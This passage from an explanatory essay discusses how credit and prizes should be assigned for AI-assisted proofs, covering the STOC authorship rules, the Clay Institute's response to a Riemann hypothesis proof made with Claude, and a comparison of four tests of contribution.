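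In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit suggests that published prompts could also let mathematicians treat a result differently if someone got it just by telling an agent to "solve problem X." One of his readers doubted that the companies would provide this information, because mathematicians "have no leverage over them."

OpenAI's release of October 6 was an early test of the proposed rules. In AHM (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's "central premise." The group had first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, which OpenAI plainly had not done. But the group wrote the rest of its advice for companies that would carry on anyway, so a company could reject that first request and still publish its prompts and cite earlier work properly. The association also objected to the release of more than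 700 files at once, which it called a demonstration of power rather than scholarship.

### Explaining the proof on camera

Researchers submit results like the Aaronson-Ambainis proof to the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. For the 2027 conference, every listed author must be human and take responsibility for the submission, and nobody may be an author of more than five papers. The organizers make all submissions public, with the authors' names, and require a 20- to 30-minute video explaining each paper.

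The organizers describe these rules as experiments. According to STOC, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The organizers worried about speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own work. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and STOC's public list shows 1,665.

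At least one listed author must present the video and be visible in it. AI may help with the slides and editing but may not give the talk. STOC calls the video supplementary, and reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. These rules give the talk a lot of weight, even though some good mathematicians are bad speakers.

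Physical Superintelligence announced its proof four days after the deadline for papers. If the rule had applied, a video by Turturean would have shown how well he understands the proof, which nobody can tell from his name on the paper. It wouldn't have shown who found the argument, because someone who had spent a month studying the exposition might give an equally good talk.

The rule also gives a prompter who can't explain a proof a reason to find a co-author who can. Blanc and colleagues wanted no share in the discovery, but others who explain proofs might accept co-authorship. Working out why a machine's proof is true could reasonably count as the substantial intellectual contribution that the Association for Computing Machinery, the conference's sponsor, requires of every author.

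### Who gets the million dollars?

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude." He released it as Lean code (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

Alpöge seems to have been more of a driver than Turturean was. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes his account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But he released the proof before he had mastered all its mathematics, and said he intended to understand it and write it up properly.

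The Clay Mathematics Institute considers a solution for its million-dollar prize only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it. Nobody can submit a solution directly to the institute. The full rules (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022) say that the institute alone decides whether a solution has been accepted and that it will not explain its decisions to the people whose work it evaluates.

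Alpöge had released code without a paper, so the two-year waiting period had presumably not begun. If a qualifying journal published a paper in 2027, the institute could award the prize in 2029 at the earliest.

The Clay Mathematics Institute responded to his announcement on December 4 in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but said that reaching "rigorous human understanding" of the proof would be arduous. It acknowledged that it had written the rules when computers and formal proof checking were much less developed, though it maintained that the rules' principles of correctness and broad acceptance through understanding remain valid. It didn't say whether Alpöge, Anthropic or anyone else would receive the money, or how it would treat Claude's part in the work.

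Three months earlier, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) had noted that the prize rules also cover "assigning credit." theHigherGeometer quotes one of these rules, which applies when a solution depends crucially on insights someone had already published. The institute may mention the earlier work in the prize citation, recommend including its author in the award, or do both.

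theHigherGeometer imagined the Navier-Stokes prize going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose program led to the solution, on the ground that the institute can't give it to an AI. The rule allows the institute to include earlier authors in an award, so giving them the whole prize would stretch it.

theHigherGeometer also reports that OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize. That doesn't rule out an award to people who work there. OpenAI is the only author of the Navier-Stokes paper, but the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together, according to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026). The institute would have to find out what each of those mathematicians did.

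The institute's award for the Poincaré conjecture is a partial precedent. Grigori Perelman posted his proof online, and other mathematicians spent years writing detailed explanations that helped convince everyone else. The institute offered Perelman the whole prize. He declined it, saying that Richard Hamilton, whose program he had completed, had contributed just as much.

If the institute follows that precedent, the people who make the Riemann proof understandable will get none of the prize, even though their work will make it possible to award. Leaving out the expositors was easier to justify in Perelman's case, because he had found the proof himself. Claude supplied much of the Riemann proof, and the institute says it is waiting for human understanding, so the expositors would have a better claim to a share than Perelman's expositors did.

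### Four tests, five claimants

Most of these proposals rely on one of four tests. Cohen Ganot tests for control over the work, and Guo tests for the human contribution left after the subtraction. Publishers and STOC want authors who can take responsibility for a result. Patent law requires conception, which here means having had the idea of the proof.

The table applies each test to the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. Turturean appears twice, because he ran the harness and had also built it.

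| Claimant | Control | Residual contribution | Ability to answer | Conception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posers: Aaronson and Ambainis | Nothing; they did not direct the run | Credit for the question and for turning it into one about polynomials, but for their own paper | Nothing; they did not vouch for the proof | Credit for the conjecture, not the proof |
| Prompter: Turturean | Credit for the goal and the decision to publish; little for the method | A little, for picking a known problem and taking responsibility | Most of the credit; how well he could explain the proof unaided is unknown | Nothing, unless reading a proof counts as conceiving it |
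| Harness builder: Turturean | Unknown; depends on how far the harness directed the search | Unknown; depends on whether a standard harness would have worked as well | Credit for the software, not the proof | Probably nothing; unknown whether the harness supplied part of the strategy |
| Model developer: Anthropic | A little, for training the model and giving access to it | Nothing for this proof; training a general model is a separate achievement | Nothing; Turturean took responsibility | Nothing; its engineers had no idea of the proof in advance, as far as anyone has said |
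| Expositors: Blanc and colleagues | Credit for the exposition only | Some, for insight into the proof; how much a model could have done is unknown | Credit for explaining the proof, but they are not its guarantors | Nothing; they attribute the key ideas to the original proof |

Under all four tests, Anthropic gets little or no credit for this theorem. Fortnow's rule, read literally, instead gives the developers of an unreleased model authorship of what the model proves. None of the tests counts the posers or the expositors as discoverers of the proof, although both deserve credit for other work. No person gets full credit for the central inequality under any of the tests.

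The rules differ most on Turturean's share. He gets most of the credit if it goes to whoever is accountable for the result, and probably none if it goes to whoever conceived the proof. So it could be right both to call him the author and to say he didn't discover the proof.

Repeated runs could measure the effect of a prompt and also fill in much of the harness builder's row. Someone with access to the non-public model could compare how it performs in Turturean's harness and in a simple program that only restarts it, then do the same with a weaker model. If the non-public model usually succeeded in both settings, the harness added little. If even the weaker model succeeded in the harness but failed without it, Turturean would deserve a large share of the credit for building it. The runs would have to use models trained before the proof appeared and cut off from the internet.

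People would also adapt their work to whichever test decided their careers. If control earned credit, prompters would have a reason to interrupt a run that was going well, because a transcript full of redirections looks like control. Under Guo's rule, a student who spent a year proving a lemma would get no credit for it if a standard model could prove it in an hour. Mathematicians would therefore have less reason to do calculations or checks that a model could do, although doing them by hand is one way students learn to tell when a model is wrong.

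Rewarding people who can answer for a proof usefully encourages them to study it, but they could have got the proof anywhere. Mongardi's buyer of a finished paper, for example, could learn it well enough to give an excellent talk.

The conception test gives prompters the strongest reason to be dishonest. If a saved transcript shows that the key idea came from the model, a prompter who wants credit for it will be tempted to delete the transcript and describe the idea as their own hunch. A more careful cheat could write down 20 possible strategies before each run, then point afterwards to whichever one most resembled the proof.

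Institutions can use different tests for different decisions. A journal mainly needs someone who can answer for the paper, so it has good reason to accept Turturean as the author. A hiring committee cares more about what a candidate contributed beyond what a model would have done anyway, and for Turturean that depends largely on the harness. If a dozen people had built the harness, the committee would also need to know what each did. Harvard CMSA recommends that mathematicians develop ways to credit participation in large collaborations, which few of them needed until recently.
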